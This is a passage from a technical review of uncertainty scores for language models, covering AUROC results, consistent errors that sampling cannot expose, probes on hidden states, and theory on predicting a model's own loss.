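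Reasoning models were better calibrated because they were more accurate. The models' confidence was already high, and reasoning made more of their answers correct. An analysis found no significant difference between the reasoning models' calibration and what their accuracy would predict.

### Stronger models

In the OPT table, the uncertainty scores' AUROC on TriviaQA rises with model size, from 0.52 to about 0.70. Most of the rise happens among models that are very small by current standards, and the 13-billion-parameter model does slightly worse than the one half its size. The much newer models in SALT showed no clear relation between accuracy and how well a model's probabilities ranked its own errors. On an additional maze task, the models that found better paths were worse at ranking their steps, though this comparison included only a few models.

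Kernel entropy also shows no trend on short questions. The table combines the OPT result with figures from Cox and colleagues for GPT-3.5 and from Walha and colleagues for two newer models. The score for GPT-3.5 is the variance of the embedded answers, which closely matches kernel entropy.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-13B, without an embedder | 0.69 | not tested |
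| GPT-3.5, 12 answers | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4, 10 answers | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick, 10 answers | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The labels and embedders differ between studies, so small differences between rows mean little. In every row, errors are harder to predict on Natural Questions. Its questions come from real searches, and some are ambiguous or have incomplete reference answers, which lowers the AUROC of any score. LLaMA 4 Maverick, the larger of the two newest models, has the lower AUROC on both sets.

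A realistic range for kernel entropy with current models is 0.7 to 0.85 on short factual questions. For token probabilities on single entries within a long answer, it is 0.45 to 0.7. A result far above these ranges is a reason to check the labels and whether the test set mixes very easy questions with very hard ones.

### Whether extra samples pay

When token probabilities are available, the case for generating extra answers is weaker than the OPT results suggest, because single-answer scores such as G-NLL often do as well. Sampling can still do better. In experiments by Walha and colleagues, a score that used 50 answers to several wordings of a question beat kernel entropy with ten answers by 0.06 on TriviaQA with Phi-4. That gain may justify generating 50 answers in a medical application, but probably not in a casual chat.

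When only a model's text output is available, sampling is most attractive where the final answers are easy to compare. For example, grading an essay five times takes five times as much compute as grading it once, but it gives a useful uncertainty score without an embedder or an entailment model.

How well a score performs on one task only partly predicts how well it performs on another. Amit and colleagues ranked the scores based on token probabilities on SALT and on two established benchmarks. For lines of output, the SALT ranking by AUROC had a Spearman correlation of 0.68 with the ranking on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. It agreed only weakly with the ranking on MMLU-Pro, which consists of multiple-choice questions. A team screening customer emails or contracts will learn more from a few hundred graded examples of its own than from any of these rankings.

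## Consistent errors and predictors trained on known losses

A score that measures only agreement among a model's answers gives the same value to a model that always names Lyon as the capital of France and to one that always names Paris. A wrong answer that a model gives repeatedly is called a consistent error, and the share of such errors limits how high the score's AUROC can be.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, six correctly and four wrongly. The correct answers never change between samples. Two of the wrong answers vary and two never change. There are 24 pairs of one wrong and one correct answer. The 12 pairs with a varying wrong answer are in the right order, and the other 12 are ties, so AUROC is (12 + 6)/24, or 0.75. In general, if a share $c$ of the wrong answers is perfectly consistent, then

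$$\text{AUROC}\leq 1-\frac c2$$

At best, a consistent error ties with a correct answer. If some correct answers vary, it ranks below them, and the limit is lower still. A better formula for measuring agreement doesn't help, because the samples agree perfectly in both cases. (An embedder may still pick up differences in wording, but these have little to do with correctness.)

### How common consistent errors are

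*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that the sampled answers all had the same meaning for 39% of wrongly answered queries on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and for 99% on summaries of financial documents, the lowest and highest shares among its data sets. The AUROC of semantic entropy therefore can't exceed about 0.81 on AmbigQA or 0.51 on the summaries. Even among queries whose sampled answers all had the same meaning, a measure based on token probabilities had a higher median for wrong answers than for right ones on six of seven data sets.

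Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all mean the same as the wrong greedy answer. Among Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If a model goes from 300 varying and 100 self-consistent errors to 100 of each, its accuracy improves, but the limit on AUROC falls from 0.875 to 0.75.

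They then measured AUROC separately for the two kinds of error. The table shows their TriviaQA results, including those for a probe (a small classifier) trained on the model's internal states.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B, consistent errors | Llama 3.1 8B, varying errors | Qwen2.5 14B, consistent errors | Qwen2.5 14B, varying errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
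| Token probabilities | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The result for semantic entropy nearly follows from the definition of consistent errors, because Tan and colleagues used the same entailment test to identify them. The falls for the other three scores are more informative because the definition doesn't require them.

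If both tests use the same correct answers, the AUROC for all errors together is the average of the two tests' AUROCs, weighted by each kind's share of the errors. For Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy would reach an AUROC of 0.88 if 10% of the errors were consistent, 0.76 if 40% were, and 0.64 if 70% were. Two studies of the same score can therefore report very different AUROCs just because their models differ in the share of errors that are consistent.

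The count also depends on the sampling temperature. Tan and colleagues used 0.5, which makes a model's most likely tokens even more likely. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives a one-word wrong answer with probability 0.8 and a one-word correct answer with probability 0.2. All of 15 samples would then repeat the wrong answer about 4% of the time. At 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.94, and all 15 samples would repeat it about 40% of the time. Some errors that appear consistent at 0.5 would therefore produce differing answers at a higher temperature.

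Other errors would persist under almost any setting. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined only answers to which instruction-tuned models gave a probability of at least 0.95. More than 68% of these confident errors persisted across ten samples. Agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral 7B and 0.516 for Qwen 8B, while the entropy of the models' token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732, respectively.

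Rephrasing the question can expose some of these errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes a semantic illusion, which at least one rewording corrects, from a confabulation, in which the model answers every rewording wrongly without expressing uncertainty. The boundary between the two depends on how many rewordings one tries. The wrong answers in a confabulation may also differ from one wording to another, so pooling answers over several wordings may still reveal the error.

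### The clustering argument

In their position paper, Chen and colleagues argue that most uncertainty scores for language models are a form of unsupervised clustering, which groups similar items without labels. Semantic entropy sorts answers into groups, and $U_{\mathrm{EigV}}$ uses the same eigenvalues that one family of clustering methods uses to estimate the number of groups. Finding tight groups in data doesn't show that they correspond to anything real. Similarly, Chen and colleagues argue that these scores measure whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, not whether they are true.

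They extend the argument to P(True), but their evidence is weaker. In their plot of Qwen2.5 32B's internal states, answers with high P(True) lie close together. But the model computes P(True) from those states, so some separation would appear even if P(True) were unrelated to correctness. On the consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied, P(True) had AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.75, so it carries some information that agreement lacks.

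Chen and colleagues also compared the lists of questions that were most uncertain under each of three scores, using Qwen2.5 32B on the science question set QASC. The Jaccard similarity of two lists is the number of questions on both divided by the number on at least one. The percentages, which are not in the paper, are calculated from this similarity and give the share of each list that also appears on the other.

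| Pair of scores | Jaccard, top 10% | Shared | Jaccard, top 30% | Shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy and P(True) | 0.080 | 15% | 0.229 | 37% |
| Semantic entropy and $U_{\mathrm{EigV}}$ | 0.134 | 24% | 0.266 | 42% |
| $U_{\mathrm{EigV}}$ and P(True) | 0.224 | 37% | 0.404 | 58% |
| Two random lists | 0.053 | 10% | 0.176 | 30% |

Semantic entropy and P(True) agree on which answers are most uncertain only slightly more than random lists would. A team that reviews the most uncertain tenth of its answers would therefore review mostly different answers depending on which score it used. However, this result comes from one model and one data set, and it is somewhat at odds with the claim that the scores all do the same thing. If the scores flag different questions, combining them may find more errors.

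The paper exempts three groups of methods. Token-level entropy and perplexity don't compare answers, but the paper dismisses them as poor performers on free-form text. The good results of G-NLL, the negative log-likelihood of the greedy answer, weaken that dismissal. Ensembles compare separately trained models, but most users can't afford to train several large ones. Supervised methods, which the paper recommends, learn from answers already labelled right or wrong.

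One objection is that an uncertainty score should describe the model's belief, so a model that firmly answers "Lyon" should get a low score. Chen and colleagues reply that such a score is of little use as a warning, and that researchers already judge scores by whether they predict correctness.

They also propose a stricter test than AUROC. It measures the share of errors caught when only a very small share of correct answers, such as 0.1%, is falsely flagged. A score based on agreement can't catch perfectly consistent errors at this false-alarm rate, because any threshold low enough to flag them also flags every perfectly consistent correct answer.

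### What agreement still predicts on average

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that agreement remains informative in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. In more than 650 experiments on trivia, factual questions and mathematics, they sampled 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. For base models, which are trained only to predict text, this confidence was nearly always well calibrated when the models answered without written reasoning. For example, when 70% of a model's answers agreed, the majority answer was correct about 70% of the time.

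Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on the training loss. Suppose a model is correct on only 60% of the questions where 70% of its answers agree. Making all wordings of its most common answer slightly less likely on those questions would reduce its loss. They prove that a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss. They conjecture that training finds such an adjustment whenever it is easy to learn, which requires the model to predict its own mix of answers before generating the first word.

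To test this, they trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict that mix from the question alone. This worked best for the models that were best calibrated.

The theory doesn't cover models trained with other objectives, and these were often poorly calibrated. A version of Mistral 7B whose training included direct preference optimization, which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, was much worse calibrated than the base model. Instruction-tuned models were typically overconfident. Base models that wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems were underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always correct even when only a modest share of the samples agreed on it.

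A calibrated model can still make consistent errors. If it gives its main answer with probability 0.95, 15 samples all agree on that answer 46% of the time, and 5% of such answers are wrong. Calibration keeps these errors rare among answers on which all samples agree, but this isn't guaranteed for an overconfident model.

Chen and colleagues show that, for any model, agreement can't reveal a particular consistent error. Agreement can still predict average accuracy well, as Nakkiran and colleagues show, though mainly for base models, which few people use directly. For a deployed model, the share of consistent errors has to be measured.

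Training might also make agreement between a model's samples a more reliable sign of correctness. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards a model for correct answers and adds a second reward that makes agreement track correctness. This method requires questions with known answers and the ability to train the model.

### Adding a second model

In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) estimated how well agreement between a model's answers can predict errors on its own. They sampled ten answers per question, measured how strongly each answer entailed the others, and trained a neural network on correctness labels to predict errors from these values. On SQuAD and TriviaQA, the best existing scores predicted errors almost as well as the trained network for all three models tested. The network's performance only approximates the best achievable, but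 the result suggests that new formulas for agreement would improve predictions little.

Comparing the answers with those of a second model raised the limit. This is because the kernel score contains $\|P\|_k^2-2\,\mathbb E[k(\hat Y,y)]$. One model's samples are enough for the first term, but the second requires the reference $y$, which a second model's answers can stand in for. If the second model is always right, the similarity between the two models' answers measures how often the first is correct.

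With Llama 3 70B as the second model, AUROC rose by up to 0.10 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions, averaged over the models tested. Even a weaker second model often helped.

To save compute, Xue and colleagues consult the second model only when the first model's answers show intermediate agreement. They still had to consult it on 72% to 87% of questions to keep 95% of the gain. The rule also accepts the most consistent answers without a check, so it misses errors the first model makes consistently, which are the ones a second model is most needed to catch. A team with a limited budget could catch some of these errors by sending some of the consistent answers to the second model too.

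A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Tan and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that models with similar training data or designs may share more errors.

### Proxy failure

Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, use the term proxy failure for a score that stops tracking correctness when the model or data changes. They prove a limit based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing the score $S$ tells us about whether the answer is correct, $C$. If $p_c$ is the share of correct answers and the scores have no ties, then

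$$\Big|\text{AUROC}-\tfrac12\Big|\leq\sqrt{\frac{I(C,S)}{2p_c(1-p_c)}}$$

When half of the answers are correct, AUROC must lie between 0.4 and 0.6 if mutual information is 0.005 nats, but the formula allows any AUROC if mutual information is above 0.125 nats. When 90% of the answers are correct, mutual information of 0.005 nats allows values from 0.33 to 0.67.

A score can identify every error and still have an AUROC of 0.5. This can happen when wrong answers have either very high or very low scores and correct ones lie in between.

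A second result shows that predictive entropy can carry almost no information about correctness. The proof constructs a model that chooses between a correct and a wrong response, which differ at one key point and are otherwise equally predictable. "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Lyon" could be such a pair. The proof does not show that this failure is common in real models.

#### Mapping scores to correctness

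Their remedy, Truth AnChoring, trains a small neural network to convert a score into a probability that the answer is correct. The method needs only the scores and correctness labels for some answers. With Ministral 3 8B, averaged over ten scores, it reduced the calibration error by 17 points on TriviaQA, 27 on SciQ and 22 on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things. It raised AUROC by 0.03, 0.05 and 0.03 respectively.

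The larger gains in AUROC need closer examination. In the table, the CoE-R and CoE-C scores are based on how a model's internal states change from layer to layer. The last column, which is not in the paper, shows the AUROC that reversing the original score would give.

| Score, data and model | AUROC before | AUROC after | Original score reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoE-R, SciQ, Ministral 3 8B | 0.349 | 0.651 | 0.651 |
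| CoE-C, PopQA, Gemma 2 9B | 0.175 | 0.822 | 0.825 |
| Perplexity, TriviaQA, Ministral 3 8B | 0.819 | 0.819 | 0.181 |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA, Ministral 3 8B | 0.554 | 0.747 | 0.446 |

For the first two, the network probably did little more than learn to reverse the score. Using a few labels to check the score's direction and then changing its sign would have worked almost as well. For perplexity, the network improved calibration but didn't change the ranking. The gain for semantic entropy requires a more complicated relation. Semantic entropy's starting values in this study, from 0.37 to 0.61 for the three models in the main table, are also unusually low, so the gain may not carry over to other set-ups.

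A low calibration error doesn't show that the mapping works. When Srey and colleagues corrupted half of the training labels for TriviaQA, the calibration error fell by 23 points, more than it did with clean labels. A network can get a low calibration error by giving every answer nearly the same probability, close to the overall accuracy, but this doesn't rank the answers by how likely they are to be correct.

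The mapping also can't distinguish "Paris" from "Lyon" if both have the same score. If 10% of perfectly consistent answers are wrong, it should give each of them a 10% chance of error. That estimate is better than zero, but identifying the wrong answers requires other information, which is why combining two different scores often raised AUROC. CUE, a competing method that also uses the text, raised AUROC by 0.07 on average with Ministral, compared with 0.04 for Truth AnChoring, but improved calibration less.

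### Classifiers on hidden states

A language model computes a long vector, called a hidden state, at every layer for each token. To train a classifier on these vectors, researchers grade a set of answers, save the hidden state at the last token of each, and fit a small network to predict whether the answer is wrong. The trained classifier can score an answer without extra samples, but it requires access to the model's hidden states.

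Such classifiers detected consistent errors better than the other single-model methods that Tan and colleagues tested, though with a lower AUROC than for varying errors. Tan and colleagues' cross-model probe also feeds the answer to a second model and trains another classifier on that model's hidden states. Its final score is a weighted average of the two classifiers' scores.

The classifier on Qwen2.5 7B's own states had an AUROC of 0.825 on that model's consistent errors on SciQ. Adding a classifier from Llama 3.2 3B raised the AUROC to 0.845, and adding one from Llama 3.1 70B instead raised it to 0.879. The Llama 3.1 70B classifier reached 0.874 alone, so most of the information in that combination came from the 70B model.

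Liang and colleagues measured how much information about correctness each stage of a model's computation contains. The stages are the updates that attention heads and other components add to the hidden state, the hidden state itself, the token probabilities the model computes from it, and the meanings of the resulting answers. Each stage depends on the one before and can discard information but not add any. They trained a classifier on features of the meanings of the greedy answer and 20 sampled answers, then added features from progressively earlier stages.

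| Features available | TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | PopQA, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | MMLU, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meanings | 0.871 | 0.882 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| And token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| And hidden states | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| And component updates | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

Adding both hidden states and token probabilities to meanings raised the AUROC by 0.001 to 0.043 across all three models and data sets. A classifier can make worse use of more features, so the slight fall in the last row for PopQA doesn't contradict the theory. The stages hardly differed on MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

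These gains are smaller than the advantage Tan and colleagues found for probes, but Liang and colleagues average over all errors, including many that disagreement between samples already exposes. Hidden states helped most when they kept only the answers with the most confident token probabilities. Hidden states are therefore worth using mainly to catch confident errors or to avoid generating 20 samples.

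### When a trained predictor can beat the model's own estimate

Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) study this question for binary classification in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*. A model gives each input $x$ a probability $p(x)$ that its label $y$ is 1. The self-entropy predictor estimates the loss by assuming that $p(x)$ is correct. It is the counterpart of kernel entropy, which equals the expected kernel score when the model's distribution is correct.

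For squared loss, the estimate is

$$H(p)=p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$$

Subtracting it from the actual loss gives

$$(y-p)^2-p(1-p)=(y-p)(1-2p)$$

If the model gives label 1 probability $p$ and the true probability is $q$, the self-entropy predictor is off by $(q-p)(1-2p)$ on average. For example, when $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.6$, self-entropy is 0.09 but the expected loss is 0.33.

At $p=1/2$, the squared loss is 1/4 for either label, so self-entropy predicts it with zero error even if the label is 1 in 90% of cases. Predicting the squared loss therefore reveals nothing about how wrong the model is at this probability. Other losses have blind spots at other probabilities, so Gollakota and colleagues suggest trying several losses.

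#### Levels of access

A loss predictor that uses more information can do better. The theory links each level of access to a particular fault in the model.

| Level | Information used | Fault found by beating self-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction only | $p(x)$ | Poor calibration |
| Input-aware | Also the input's features | Poor calibration within some group of inputs |
| Representation-aware, internal | Also vectors computed by the model | Poor calibration within a group that these vectors identify |
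| Representation-aware, external | Also another model's vectors or human observations | Poor calibration within a group that this outside information identifies |

By analogy, Truth AnChoring belongs to the first level, a classifier on hidden states to the third, and the cross-model probe to the fourth.

A model is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within many groups of inputs as well as overall. To measure failures of this, let $c$ be a test function with values between −1 and 1, which gives weights to inputs. The multicalibration error is the largest weighted average error that any allowed test finds:

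$$\mathrm{MCE}=\max_c\big|\mathbb E[(y-p)\,c]\big|$$

The advantage of a loss predictor is how much lower its mean squared error is than that of self-entropy. Gollakota and colleagues prove that

$$\tfrac12\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\mathrm{adv}(f)\;\leq\;\mathrm{MCE}\;\leq\;\sqrt{\max_{f\in\mathcal F'}\mathrm{adv}(f)}$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is a set of loss predictors, and $\mathcal F'$ also includes mixtures of these with self-entropy. The allowed tests are $c=(f-H(p))\,H'(p)$, where $H'(p)$ is $1-2p$ for squared loss. A loss predictor that beats self-entropy can therefore be used to identify inputs on which the model is miscalibrated. Conversely, if such a test finds a miscalibrated group, that group can be used to build a better loss predictor.

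For example, a model might predict 0.9 for every input, when the true probability is 1 for the half about history and 0.8 for the half about chemistry. The model is calibrated overall, and its self-entropy is 0.09 for every input, which matches the average loss. But the expected loss is 0.01 for history and 0.17 for chemistry. A predictor given the topic can output these two values, for an advantage of $0.08^2$, or 0.0064. The multicalibration error on the corresponding test is also 0.0064, which is between the theorem's limits of 0.0032 and 0.08.

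In their experiments with tables of bank customers, loss predictors also improved on self-entropy most for poorly calibrated models, such as naive Bayes, and barely for well-calibrated ones, such as logistic regression. A loss predictor that clearly beats self-entropy reveals a fault in the model, so one can also use it to improve the model.

#### From binary labels to generated outputs

The authors prove the theorem only for binary classification, but say many of their results extend to several classes. The simplest way to apply it to text is to let $y$ be 1 if an answer is correct and $p$ be a stated or calculated probability that it is correct. The theorem then describes how well one can predict the squared error of $p$.

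A version for kernel scores would have to treat whole distributions of outputs. The first step carries over. With $\mu_P$ for the model's mean vector and $\phi(y)$ for the vector of the reference, the kernel score minus kernel entropy is

$$S_k(P,y)-H_k(P)=2\langle\mu_P,\mu_P-\phi(y)\rangle$$

As in the binary case, this is an error in the prediction multiplied by a quantity that depends only on the prediction. With an exact-match kernel, there is again a blind spot when the model gives every possible answer the same probability. A full theorem would also need to define suitable tests for distributions of outputs, account for estimating $\mu_P$ from a few samples, and handle mistakes in the correctness labels.

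### Labels, new topics and new models

Predictors trained on known losses need graded outputs. For Truth AnChoring, eight labels improved calibration on TriviaQA and SciQ but lowered AUROC on PopQA by 0.51 on average. With 128 labels, the average change in AUROC was between −0.01 and +0.05 on the three data sets. A few hundred labels are therefore a sensible minimum even for converting a single score, and a classifier that takes vectors with thousands of entries may need many more.

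Trained predictors usually perform worse on new topics. A mapping trained on SciQ still reduced the calibration error on PopQA by 19 points, but it lowered AUROC by 0.06. For the consistent errors of Mistral 12B on TriviaQA, a hidden-state classifier trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.82, and one trained on SciQ had 0.69. A hidden-state classifier also has to be retrained for each model, because the coordinates of hidden states have different meanings in different models.

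A random split of the questions can hide this problem, because every topic then appears in both training and test data. Holding out whole topics better shows how the predictor will perform on new ones. The comparison should also include the original uncertainty score, calibrated on the same labels, and a predictor given only the question. If the trained predictor doesn't beat both baselines, its extra information isn't helping.

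Consistent errors need a separate test, which requires many graded answers. If 10% of answers are wrong and 40% of those errors are consistent, 1,000 graded answers contain only 40 consistent errors. With that many, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.80 is about ±0.08. The false-alarm rate of 0.1% that Chen and colleagues suggest is even harder to test, because it allows fewer than one false alarm among the 900 correct answers. A rate of 1%, or nine false alarms, is more realistic for a test of this size.
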